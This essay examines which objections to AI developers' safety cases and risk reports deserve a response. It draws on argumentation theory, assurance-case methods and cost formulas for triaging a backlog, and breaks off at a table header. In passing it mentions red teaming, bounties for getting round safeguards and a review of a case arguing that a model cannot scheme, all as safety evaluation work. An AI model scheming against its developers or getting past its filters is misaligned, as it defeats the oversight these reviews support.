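# Which objections to AI safety cases and lab claims warrant a response

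## Safety claims, objections and the limits of reviewers' time

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish arguments and test results to show that those systems are safe enough to release. Security researchers, academics, hired reviewers, bloggers and others send in or publish objections. Some objections expose real flaws, but many rest on a mistake, repeat an earlier point, or concern something too small to matter. No developer has the staff to investigate them all, so each developer chooses, openly or by default, which to answer.

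### Safety cases, risk reports and system cards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Other industries took it up after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of just following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. In the paper's sketch of a safety case for a large AI model, the objective is to keep the yearly chance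 that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million.

A small invented case shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that a developer wants to open a chat assistant to the public.

- Top claim: public release does not make it significantly easier for a novice to produce a chemical weapon.
- Supporting claim A: a filter blocks almost all requests for help with production. Evidence: the filter stopped 995 of 1,000 harmful test requests.
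- Supporting claim B: whatever gets past the filter does not take a novice far. Evidence: in a two-week laboratory trial, novices who had the unfiltered assistant did no better than novices who had only a search engine.

The argument is the reasoning from each test result to the claim above it, and from A and B together to the top claim.

AI developers also publish documents that serve much the same purpose as safety cases under other names. One is the risk report, a developer's published assessment of the risks of its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to publish one every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) looks much like a safety case. The section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, two of which have sub-claims. Claim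 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 7 is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. A list of limitations follows, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The policy also requires a judgement on whether the models' benefits justify their risks, and critics can dispute that judgement too.

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. The card shares much of its content with a risk report, but it need not set out an explicit argument, so a critic may have to work out which claim a test result supports. Blog posts, interviews and launch announcements are even less structured. The term "lab claim" covers all of these, since it means any public statement by an AI developer about what its system can do, how safe it is or how the developer tested it.

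These documents are worth little if nobody challenges them. Feakins and colleagues use the engineering term "paper safety" for a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise and merely rubber-stamps a decision. They think this could happen to AI safety cases, because the arguments rely on tests at the time of release and barely address choices made earlier in development. Criticism from people who had no part in the decision is one of the few protections, so a developer cannot solve its workload problem by ignoring that criticism.

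### Claim, evidence and inference

An objection is a stated reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step from evidence to claim. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for an objection that, if true, would weaken or overturn part of the argument. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they attack, and Prakken, in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, reaches the same division through formal argumentation theory.

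In the chat assistant's case, a user could dispute claim B directly by publishing a transcript in which the assistant explains a complete and workable production route. If the transcript is genuine, it is strong evidence against the claim, however carefully the developer ran its trial. Goodenough calls this kind of objection a rebutting defeater.

An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, a critic might learn that the developer's own staff wrote the 1,000 test requests, all in English and in the style of the examples they had used to train the filter. The filter may still work well, but the figure of 995 in 1,000 is no longer a good reason to think so.

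The inference can fail even when the evidence is sound. Suppose that the two-week laboratory trial was honest and its result correct, but that a determined attacker would work for a year. Running the same trial again with more people would not answer this objection, which Goodenough calls an undercutting defeater. In his software example, a developer concludes that a program is reliable because an automatic scan finds no coding errors. But even a perfect scan of that kind cannot find timing errors, a confusing user interface or a mistake in the specification.

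The part of a claim that an objection targets affects how much work it takes to answer. A tester can rerun the prompts from the transcript in an afternoon. Answering the complaint about the two-week trial requires a new study, or at least someone who knows enough about laboratory work to say what a year-long trial would add.

How much of an argument an objection puts at risk also depends on which claim it challenges. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that when a claim loses its support, so does every claim that rests on it, up to the top. But the main conclusion does not depend on every claim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and developers' risk assessments, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November,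 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had been harsher about the previous report, from February. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, which leaves open whether that conclusion was true.

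A material objection is one that, if true, would change the conclusion, the system or the decision. The November disagreement did not change the main conclusion, but it could still be material because a company that has crossed its own warning threshold may face different decisions.

### Who raises objections and who has to answer

Objections reach developers through several channels, and the person who has to answer differs from one to the next.

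| Channel | What arrives | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws | A method for getting round a safeguard | The programme's staff, who also decide on payment |
| Red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a system fail | A list of failures, with the steps that led to them | The team responsible for the system or safeguard |
| Commissioned external review | A judgement on a whole risk report or safety case | The developer's executives and the report's writers |
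| Peer review | Referees' criticisms of a research paper | The paper's authors, before an editor or committee |
| Comments to a regulator | Objections to a proposed rule or decision | The regulator, so far as the law obliges it |
| Public critique | Essays, papers, open letters, posts | Nobody in particular |

Even within one company, the duty to respond depends on who raises the objection. If an employee reports a possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, documenting the report and its findings, and updating the board every quarter. It commits to less when external reviewers object to a risk report. The policy asks them to judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is strong and whether they disagree with its key claims. These questions roughly match the division into evidence, inference and claim. Anthropic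 expects to "invest some time in answering follow-up questions", but the section on external review does not require it to reply to disagreements that reviewers publish.

Another weakness of commissioned review is that the company under review may control what is published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

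Public critics have the most freedom, but they have the weakest claim to a reply and their objections are the hardest to process. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, mixes praise for the report's definition of misalignment with "important nitpicks" about the same definition and broader complaints about how companies change their own rules. Before anyone can answer it, someone has to read it through and pull out the separate objections. This work can be worthwhile. When readers pointed out that a passage in the third version of the policy could mean either a doubling of AI progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity, Anthropic (2026) rewrote the definition in a few sentences to say that it meant the former.

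### Why the objections do not run out

New objections to the safety of a bridge or a reactor tend to become rarer. Engineers build these to a specification and analyse the known hazards, and the safety argument then largely settles until the next design change, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). The safety argument for an AI model does not settle in this way, because developers discover what the model can do after training it, its behaviour shifts with the wording of a request, and its supplier may update it without the agreement of the businesses that rely on it.

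A public chat assistant has many users, who can ask it anything, so a claim that none of them will get dangerous help covers every combination of user, request, language and attached tool. If there are 50 kinds of harm, 40 languages, 30 known tricks for getting round a filter and 10 sets of tools, there are 600,000 combinations, and a critic can say of any one of them that the developer has not tested it. A team that tested 1,000 a day would need 600 days, by which time the company would have published at least three more risk reports. In practice, one good test can answer thousands of these objections at once, so the number of distinct objections is far smaller. It still has no obvious upper limit, because someone can always think of a new trick.

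Answers to objections also raise new objections. Goodenough splits the doubt that a software scan missed some errors into four: the tool cannot detect certain errors, someone used it incorrectly, the person reviewing its warnings dismissed a real one, or the scan left out some of the code. Answering each one requires evidence, which a critic can also question.

Until recently, the effort of writing objections limited how many people wrote. In 2024, researchers were still finding out whether language models could produce useful objections to safety cases. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested this in two case studies, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) tested it for a single model. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* listed as complete a goal of using an internal method to find at least as much as the hundreds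 of participants in its bug bounty could. The company had built an automated system to look for ways past the filters on its models.

AI also speeds up some of the checking. A computer can rerun a suspicious prompt a thousand times overnight. It is harder to automate judging whether a two-week trial is too short to support conclusions about a year's work, or whether a set of test requests resembles the training data too closely. Anyone with a chatbot can produce a fluent page making either complaint in a minute, but a specialist may need a day to check whether it is valid.

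### How a backlog grows

A team of four reviewers who each work 40 hours a week can close 20 objections a week if each one takes eight hours to investigate properly. If more than 20 arrive each week, the backlog grows by the excess, and the wait in weeks for a new objection is the backlog divided by 20.

| Arrivals per week | Weekly growth | Backlog after 26 weeks | Wait for a new arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
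| 18 | 0 | 0 | Days |
| 30 | 10 | 260 | 13 weeks |
| 90 | 70 | 1,820 | 91 weeks |

A fifth reviewer would raise the team's capacity to 25 objections a week. With 30 arriving each week, the backlog would still grow, but half as fast. A 13-week wait is already awkward for a company that may publish a new risk report after three months, because the disputed report could be out of date by the time the answer arrives. Serious objections wait as long as silly ones if the team takes them in order of arrival.

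The team therefore has to triage, deciding which objections to investigate, in what order and with how much effort. A ten-minute first look at each of the 90 objections that arrive weekly takes 15 hours. That leaves 145 hours, enough for 18 full investigations. This clears the backlog of unread mail, but 72 people a week will not get a full investigation, and the team may have misjudged some of their objections in the first look.

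### Four grades of response

The developer need not ignore those 72 people. The quickest response is acknowledgement, which confirms that the objection has arrived but doesn't assess its merit. A reasoned dismissal rejects the objection and explains why, for example because it duplicates an earlier one or concerns a version of the assistant that the developer has withdrawn. A substantive answer addresses the objection with an argument or a test. For example, the developer of the chat assistant might collect new requests in 20 languages from people who have never seen the training data, and publish how many the filter stopped. The last level of response is revision, in which the developer changes the claim or the system.

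Goodenough's list of ways to deal with contrary evidence shows how broad these grades are. A developer can make a revision, either by fixing the system or by restricting the claim so that it no longer covers the case in which the system failed. It can give a substantive answer by showing that the reported error is not an error. It can also accept the evidence and lower its stated confidence, which leaves a residual doubt that the developer has assessed and openly accepted.

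The person who sends an objection has some influence over how it is graded. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) sets out 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, or challenges to a safety case, drawn up after a survey of 46 papers. Two of the criteria are a rationale and a defined scope. Nobody can properly evaluate a challenge that gives no reasons, or show that it is false if it doesn't specify where it applies. "Your tests are inadequate" meets neither criterion, and a developer can fairly dismiss it in one line. The criteria also apply to the developer, which should record why it dismissed an objection, because later reviewers can learn as much from rejected arguments as from accepted ones.

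Giving reasons takes time, though perhaps less than one would expect. If the imaginary team spends 15 minutes writing a reason for every objection it does not investigate, it can manage 75 reasoned dismissals and 15 investigations a week, three fewer investigations than if it gave no reasons. These invented numbers cannot settle whether that is worthwhile. The answer depends on how often 15 minutes is enough to find the right reason, what the team would have learned from the three lost investigations, and how much an audience reads into silence.

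Which objections warrant a response, how strong should each response be, and what happens to a safety argument's credibility when some objections go unanswered? Philosophers and safety engineers have studied whether an argument must answer every challenge, and others have proposed formulas for ranking challenges. Software companies have years of records from bug bounties, and AI developers have shorter records from their own bounties and red teams. Experience at scientific journals and conferences shows how heavy workloads affect peer review, and courts have had to decide when an agency may leave a comment unanswered. Researchers can also draw on published exchanges between AI developers and their critics, and on experiments on how people interpret a failure to reply. Much of the best evidence comes from outside AI, from settings where the claims were narrower and the objections took longer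 to write.

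## Theory: whether every objection must be answered

Suppose the developer of the chat assistant has published its safety case and received 1,000 objections that nobody has read. The developer might be entitled to keep saying that the assistant is safe, or it might have to say so with less confidence, or stop saying so until somebody has read the objections. Each answer has support from theories of argument and of knowledge, because these theories disagree about how an unanswered objection affects a claim.

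### When one attack is enough

The strictest rule comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Dung ignores the content of arguments and keeps only a list of them and a record of which ones attack which. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments if, for each argument that attacks it, the set contains one that attacks the attacker. A set is admissible if none of its members attack each other and each is acceptable with respect to the set.

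A cautious reasoner can work out what to accept step by step. The first step is to accept every argument that nothing attacks. The next is to add every argument that these defend, then every argument that the enlarged set defends, until there is nothing left to add. Dung calls the result the grounded extension. Three arguments about the chat assistant's filter show how it works:

- A: The filter stopped 995 of 1,000 harmful test requests, so it blocks almost all such requests.
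- B: The developer's staff wrote the test requests in the style of the filter's training examples, so the result is a poor guide to other people's requests.
- C: Records show that an outside firm wrote the test requests and never saw the training examples.

| Arguments so far | Attacks | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | A |
| A, B | B on A | B |
| A, B, C | B on A, C on B | A, C |

B alone is enough to make the reasoner reject A. Once C is added, the reasoner accepts it because nothing attacks it, and C defends A against B. The reasoner then accepts A as fully as if nobody had objected. Dung sums up the principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best".

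If the developer's laboratory trial finds that the assistant does not help novices and a critic's equally good trial finds that it does, each result attacks the other. Under Dung's theory, a credulous reasoner may accept either result, because each can defend itself, while a sceptical reasoner accepts neither. The sceptical reading suits safety cases better because the burden of proof is on the developer.

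The theory ignores the content of arguments, so it treats all attacks alike. If nobody replied to the objection "Your tests are inadequate," it would defeat A just as B does, and a careless one-line dismissal would restore A just as C does. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as an attack before applying the theory.

Under this rule, the safety claim of the developer with the full inbox depends on messages that nobody has opened. If even one contains an attack that nobody can answer, the claim fails, however good the answers to the other 999 are. The developer can say at most that its claim survives the objections it has read, and a developer that reads none could say the same.

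### A budget for unanswered objections

Dung's rule can leave a reasoner with no argument to act on. *Weighted argument systems* (Dunne, Hunter and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a house that is affordable, large enough and well located, but has subsidence that would cost too much to fix. The arguments for and against buying it attack each other, so a sceptical reasoner accepts neither, although the subsidence is plainly the stronger consideration.

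Their solution is to give each attack a weight, a positive number for how reluctant the reasoner would be to disregard it. The reasoner also sets an "inconsistency budget" and may disregard any group of attacks whose weights add up to no more than the budget. A budget of zero gives Dung's rule.

If B's attack on A has a weight of 3 and nobody has produced C, A is defeated under a budget of 2. With a budget of 3, the reasoner can disregard the attack and accept both A and B. Here, the developer accepts that the test requests resembled the training examples but relies on the result anyway. If the developer says this openly, B becomes a residual doubt.

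Small objections also count, because their weights add up. If 300 people each send a minor complaint about A with a weight of 0.01, the complaints have a total weight of 3.

| Objections and replies | Attacks to disregard | Smallest budget that saves A |
|---|---|---|
| B | B on A | 3 |
| B and C | None | 0 |
| B and 300 minor complaints | All 301 | 6 |
| B, C and 300 minor complaints | The 300 minor ones | 3 |

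In the last row, the minor complaints use as much of the budget as B did in the first. That is reasonable if they describe 300 separate small problems. If they repeat the same complaint 300 times, the developer should merge them before adding up the total. Otherwise, a letter-writing campaign could use up the whole budget.

A budget also lets critics disregard the developer's replies. If C's attack on B has a weight of 2, a critic with a budget of 2 can set C aside and accept B instead of A. Dunne and colleagues prefer the solution that needs the smaller budget, which here is to accept A and C with a budget of zero. They also prove that a large enough budget makes any set of arguments acceptable. A developer that chooses its budget after seeing the objections can therefore defend anything, so the budget is informative only if the developer fixes it in advance.

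One way to set the weights is to count votes for each attack, but popularity is a poor measure of danger. Another is to measure how far two arguments contradict each other, so that an objection that finds a single exception to a general rule weighs far less than one that denies the rule in every case. Claim B of the chat assistant's safety case is that whatever gets past the filter does not take a novice far. One workable production route is enough to refute that claim, so giving such an objection a low weight would be a serious mistake. Decision-makers could also rank the types of attack themselves, which fits safety work better but depends on their judgement.

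None of these methods can weigh an objection that nobody has read, and any one of the 1,000 could weigh more than the whole budget. A ten-minute first look at each would take 167 hours, just over a week for a team of four. The developer could then give rough weights to all of them and defend its claim despite the small ones, which Dung's rule would not allow.

### A duty to reply, and where it stops

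In Dung's theory, it does not matter who supplies the counter-attack, but the philosopher Ralph Johnson holds that the person who makes an argument must answer objections to it. In *Manifest Rationality* (2000), he says that premises and a conclusion are only the core of an argument, which also needs a "dialectical tier" where the arguer replies to standard objections and deals with alternative positions. According to Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, this demand follows from Johnson's view that arguments are meant to persuade people with good reasons that they can see are good. If the arguer ignores an objection that the audience takes seriously, the audience cannot see that the reasons are good, even if the objection is mistaken.

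Aikin also distinguishes two ways a reply can succeed. A restoring reply removes the objection, so that the original evidence supports the claim again. C does this by showing that outsiders wrote the test requests. A re-establishing reply supports the claim with new evidence. If B were true, the developer could still collect fresh requests from strangers and test the filter again. A good result would give readers a good reason to trust the filter, but the figure of 995 in 1,000 would remain discredited, and the developer should stop quoting it.

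Trudy Govier, another philosopher of argument, agreed that arguers should deal with objections. But a reply to an objection is itself an argument, so it too needs a dialectical tier, and so do the replies in that tier. Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, raised the possibility of a regress, and in a later book described the result as "a staircase that mounts forever". If the original argument and every reply each drew three objections, the arguer would have to give 363 replies over five rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* notes that a regress may count against a theory in itself or because it reveals some other fault. This regress reveals another fault, because it would require arguers to do the impossible, and nobody can have a duty to do that.

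Johnson (2002), in *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*, answered that the requirement applies only to model cases of argument. Johnson also drew a parallel with premises. Arguers give reasons for their premises, but nobody thinks they must give reasons for those reasons without end, and whatever stops that regress can stop this one. Some philosophers hold that certain reasons need no further argument, and others that a belief can rest on how well a whole system of beliefs fits together. Aikin describes a third view, on which every finite case leaves questions open. People stop arguing because they run out of time or their audience is satisfied, and they promise to continue if new questions come up. This view fits a risk report that the company replaces every few months.

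These replies explain why the arguer may stop somewhere, but not where. Govier proposed a limit by separating an Exhaustive Case, which deals with every objection raised up to a given date, from a Good Case, which deals only with the significant ones. An objection can be significant because it would refute the position if it were correct, or because the audience takes it seriously. Govier says the arguer should answer even a silly objection if the audience thinks it important, partly because arguers who decide for themselves which objections are significant may favour their own position. An AI company that decides which of its critics are serious has this conflict of interest.

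In *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations* (2001), Johnson considers people who receive more objections than they can answer. The philosopher John Searle had told him that replying to every critic would leave no time for anything else. Johnson accepts that such a person cannot owe everyone an answer, but he rejects answering no objections, only the easy ones, or only the most interesting ones. He thinks the duty to respond should be proportional to how much an objection could undermine the argument. He ranks sustained critiques first, followed by specific criticisms that come with reasons, objections without reasons, rival positions, and finally praise and neutral questions.

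This order suits philosophical essays better than test results. A transcript of the assistant explaining how to make a weapon contains no developed criticism, but it could overturn a safety case that a 40-page critique would not. Johnson would want the strongest threats answered first, but admits having no method for identifying the most serious criticisms.

Jonathan Adler denied that the duty exists. In *Shedding Dialectical Tiers* (2004), he argued that it would demand too much of arguers and harm the practice of arguing, and that a community has better ways to deal with objections than making each arguer answer them. Someone who has good reason to think that an objection fails may dismiss it without explaining why. This works well when others have the same evidence, as when a critic misreads a published theorem and any mathematician can correct the mistake. But many objections to AI safety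 claims concern unpublished tests, training data or internal monitoring, and only the developer can answer those. Outsiders also can't tell whether an unexplained dismissal rests on a good reason or just a convenient one.

Johnson excuses arguers from answering objections they could not be expected to know about, but the developer knows about its inbox and could open it. Answering 1,000 objections in full may be impossible, but the developer could still look through them for the most damaging. Similarly, under Govier's standard, the developer may have a Good Case if none of the 1,000 is significant, but it has no grounds for saying so.

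### Dismissing an argument without finding its flaw

The developer may read an objection and be unable to say what is wrong with it. Fantl (2018) argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* that a person can sometimes be right to dismiss an argument without being able to find its flaw. The ancient philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, and people who cannot find the faulty step in his arguments still know that things move. Fantl extends this to some controversial questions, including whether vaccines are safe.

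The argument has three premises. First, knowledge can survive a counterargument that appears flawless. Second, people should act on what they know. Third, if an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to lose confidence because of it. Someone who knows that a claim is true can therefore infer that any argument against it is misleading, and should disregard that argument.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. As a review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* explains, people often fail to find the flaw in a misleading argument, so one more failure, especially by an amateur, is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Suppose that someone is 95% sure of a claim, meets an argument against it that is sound if the claim is false and misleading if it is true, and finds no flaw. An amateur who misses the flaw in nine out of ten misleading arguments should then be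 about 94.5% sure of the claim, while a specialist who misses one in ten should be about 66% sure.

Nathan Ballantyne, a philosopher who studies the limits of knowledge, agrees that people can dismiss some arguments without finding the flaw, but gives different grounds. For example, a reader who knows the scientific consensus on smoking and cancer may reject an article that denies the link if the reader also knows that the tobacco industry funded it. Ballantyne does not think ignorance of the subject is a good reason to dismiss an argument. An amateur who realises that an expert unable to find the flaw would have to reconsider should wonder why a lack of effort justifies staying confident. Fantl replies that the amateur may reasonably expect an expert to find the flaw, but could lose this justification on learning that an expert had tried and failed.

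AI developers are in the position of the expert. They employ the specialists who built and tested the system, so if those specialists cannot find a flaw in an objection, that is real evidence for it. Fantl's argument also starts from the premise that one already knows the conclusion, but a safety case exists because nobody is yet entitled to assume that the system is safe. A company that says "we know that it is safe, so these objections must be misleading" has assumed its conclusion, and could use the same reasoning to leave all 1,000 messages unopened.

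The argument is more useful against objections that prove too much. If somebody sends a developer a clever proof that no test could provide evidence about any machine, the developer can keep testing without first finding the mistake in the proof, because engineers learn from tests every day.

### Evidence that nobody has examined

Ballantyne's *Knowing Our Limits* (2019) deals more directly with unread objections. It asks what people should believe when they know of evidence they have not seen. A psychologist may have good reasons to accept a theory but also know that some scientists think it was refuted by experiments she has not read about. Continuing to accept the theory as before seems unreasonable, even though she does not know what the experiments found.

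Philosophers disagree about how much unseen evidence can undermine a belief. Goldberg, in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, argues that the thought experiments usually cited, which Gilbert Harman published in 1973, show only that unseen evidence can prevent a belief from being knowledge. The believer may still be justified in holding it. Harman's examples do less to defend the belief of a developer who knows that the unseen evidence exists, because the full inbox is already part of the developer's evidence.

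Ballantyne argues that a large body of unseen evidence may well contain a defeater. If each of the 1,000 objections had an independent one in 1,000 chance of defeating the safety case, the chance that at least one would defeat it would be about 63%. If each had a one in 100 chance, at least one would almost certainly defeat it. But objections overlap. If the 1,000 objections made only 50 distinct points, each with a one in 100 chance, the figure would be about 40%.

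Another argument concerns whether the evidence a person has seen is a fair sample of all the evidence. Milburn, in *Unpossessed evidence*, quotes Ballantyne's definition that a sample is fair if the selection process gives every possible sample of that size the same chance of being chosen. The objections a developer has already answered rarely meet this standard, because they tend to come from reviewers the developer hired, critics with large audiences and people the staff know. Good answers to 50 of these objections are therefore little evidence that the developer could answer the 1,000 it hasn't addressed.

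The developer could draw 100 messages at random and investigate each one fully, which would take the team of four five weeks at eight hours per objection. If 30 of the 1,000 were material, the sample would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. If five were material, it would miss all five 59% of the time, and if only one were, it would miss it 90% of the time. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that material objections are uncommon, but not that there are none. The developer would do better to take a first look at all 1,000, investigate the most threatening, and then draw a random sample from the rest to estimate how often it dismissed a valid objection at first look.

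Whether the developer can meanwhile claim safety with less confidence depends on how much doubt the claim allows. After a modest loss of confidence, the developer might still be able to claim that the filter stops at least 90% of harmful requests, but not that it meets the objective Buhl and colleagues sketched, a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that some unread objection is correct, and that if so, the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000. That possibility alone adds one in a million to the yearly risk, ten times the limit. The developer can then report its test results and the number of unread objections, but it cannot claim to have met the objective.

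## Formulas and models for ranking objections

A developer with 1,000 unread objections has to decide which to investigate first and which to leave alone. Safety engineers have proposed rules for both decisions, and computer scientists have modelled ways to discourage people from sending bad objections.

### How one open doubt affects a whole safety case

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets a demanding standard for safety cases. The developer must have dealt with every doubt it has identified, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how the method tracks doubts.

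A reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of a safety case. That part, and every claim that rests on it, is then "unsupported" until someone resolves the doubt. In the chat assistant's case, an open doubt about who wrote the 1,000 test requests leaves claim A (that the filter blocks almost all harmful requests) and the top claim unsupported. Claim B keeps its support. Dung's theory would treat claim A as defeated, whereas here it may still be true, but nobody can rely on it yet.

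A doubt can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a case arguing that a light is in working order. Someone suspects that the case overlooks something, and an investigation finds that a light that works now could soon fail. This sustains the doubt, so the developer has to add a claim about how long the light will last. If the investigators had refuted the doubt, the original claims would have regained their support, and the doubt could have stayed in the file as a comment for later reviewers.

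This works when a fixed group of reviewers examines a case before release, because they eventually run out of objections. It fails if objections keep arriving. The imaginary team of four can close 20 objections a week. Even if only 18 arrive, so that no backlog builds up, the team needs 144 hours a week to investigate them, and an average of 3.6 are under investigation at any moment. If they arrive at random times, at least one will be open more than 97% of the time. The top claim would almost never have support, and anyone could block a release by sending one more objection.

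Residual doubts are meant to prevent this. The developer may accept a doubt without refuting it, but must explain why the risk is tolerable, given how likely the doubt is to be right and how much harm would follow. The method then treats the doubt as false, and the claims above it regain their support. Accepting a complaint this way that the assistant sounds too cheerful might take a minute.

Bloomfield and Rushby count a doubt as residual only if the developer knows about it, has examined it and has made a conscious decision about it, so an unread objection cannot qualify. Small risks also add up. If the objective is to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in ten million, and each accepted doubt adds one in a billion, 100 such doubts use up the whole allowance.

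*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) later applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's published argument that its model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. One outside group reviewed one document, so the review did not test how well the method works on a steady stream of objections from strangers.

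### A score for each doubt

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues propose an order for addressing doubts, while keeping the rule that a developer must eventually resolve or accept every one. Their example is a safety case for the claim that an AI system cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so part of the case relies on reacting quickly. If a new kind of AI-enabled attack appears, monitoring will detect it within one day, and the developer will update the safety case within five and take the system offline within one more.

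Barrett and colleagues consider two doubts about this seven-day promise. D1 is that new kinds of cyberattack have gone undetected for weeks. D2 is that people under pressure to keep a system running have ignored shutdown procedures.

Their method has three steps:

1. Investigate doubts that could break the logic of the argument, such as those that challenge a reasoning step.
2. Investigate doubts that, if sustained, would force the widest changes to the system or the argument.
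3. Score the remaining doubts and start with the highest score.

The second step is meant to avoid wasted work. If the developer spends a month checking a detail and then has to redesign that part of the system, it may have to check the detail again.

With equal weights, the score in the third step is:

score = (probability + impact) / effort

Probability is the chance that investigation will confirm the doubt. Effort is the team's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how hard the doubt is to resolve. Impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the team refuted the doubt, so the team must first put a number on its confidence.

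For the seven-day promise, this takes seven numbers. Each of the three supporting claims needs one number for its evidence and one for a side condition, such as where the evidence came from. The seventh is for the assumption that the three claims together are enough. Barrett and colleagues choose illustrative values between 0.6 and 0.9 and multiply them to get an overall confidence of 0.17. Refuting D1 would raise the value for the monitoring evidence from 0.6 to 0.85 and the overall confidence to 0.25, so D1 has an impact of 0.08. Refuting D2 would raise the overall confidence only to 0.20.

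| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: attacks go undetected | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| D2: staff ignore the shutdown procedure | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

Neither doubt breaks the logic or requires a much bigger change than the other, so the score decides, and the team starts with D1.

A confidence of 0.17 is far too low for a release. Barrett and colleagues therefore ask how much confidence each of the seven parts would need for the overall confidence to reach 95%. If all seven are equal, each needs about 99.3%, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve for any claim in the fragment, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case.

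The calculation is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that the promise fails if any part does, and that the parts are independent, although the same staff and budget might support all three. A developer who splits one vague claim into three precise ones can end up with a lower figure for a better argument. Two independent arguments for the same claim would give a higher figure. If each had an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 96%. Barrett and colleagues conclude, as Bloomfield and Rushby did, that such numbers are more useful for comparing options than for measuring how safe a system is. A ranking needs only comparisons, so low confidence figures do not rule it out.

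### Adding and multiplying

A more basic problem is that the score adds probability to impact. A doubt with a 0.75 probability of being correct, no impact and an effort of 0.6 scores 1.25. Another doubt with the same effort, a probability of 0.1 and an impact of 0.5 scores 1.0, so the team would investigate the doubt with no impact first. Even a doubt that is certainly mistaken, with a probability of zero, would score 0.83 with the same effort and an impact of 0.5, almost as much as D2.

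Barrett and colleagues allow teams to weight the inputs differently, and they note that the impacts in their example are about ten times smaller than the probabilities. Multiplying impact by anything above 1.3 would put the two doubts in the right order. But a probable doubt with no impact would still score above zero, so it would still outrank some less probable doubts that do have an impact.

The two inputs also describe opposite outcomes, since probability is the chance that the doubt is right and impact is what the developer gains if it is wrong. To rank objections by danger, the team would need to estimate the harm if an objection were right and nobody acted on it.

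The score makes more sense for the task Barrett and colleagues had in mind. If a team is going to resolve every doubt, the order affects only how soon it finds a flaw, so it is reasonable to start with doubts that are likely to be right and quick to check. If objections never stop arriving, the team never finishes the list. The ranking then determines which objections the team investigates at all, and a harmless one near the top can keep it from investigating a dangerous one.

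A better rule follows from comparing the costs of the two options. Let p be the probability that an objection is valid, L the loss that would follow if it were valid and the developer ignored it, beyond the cost of fixing the problem, and c the cost of investigating it. Ignoring the objection has an expected cost of p × L. Investigating it costs c, and if the investigation reliably finds real problems, it prevents the loss. The developer should therefore investigate when:

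p × L > c

If investigators would recognise only 80% of valid objections of this kind, the left side shrinks to 0.8 × p × L.

When more objections pass this test than the team has time to investigate, it should rank them by p × L / c, the expected loss prevented per dollar of investigation. Moving a dollar from an objection with a ratio of 2 to one with a ratio of 15 prevents another $13 of expected loss, so any other order wastes money. This ranking is exact only if the team can stop an investigation partway and keep part of the benefit. Otherwise, the team may have to pass over a large investigation that does not fit into the remaining hours and do several small ones instead.

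The table applies both formulas to four invented objections to the chat assistant's safety case, with staff time valued at $100 an hour. For the additive score, losses and costs are each scaled so that the largest is 1.

| Objection | Probability | Loss | Cost | p × L / c | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
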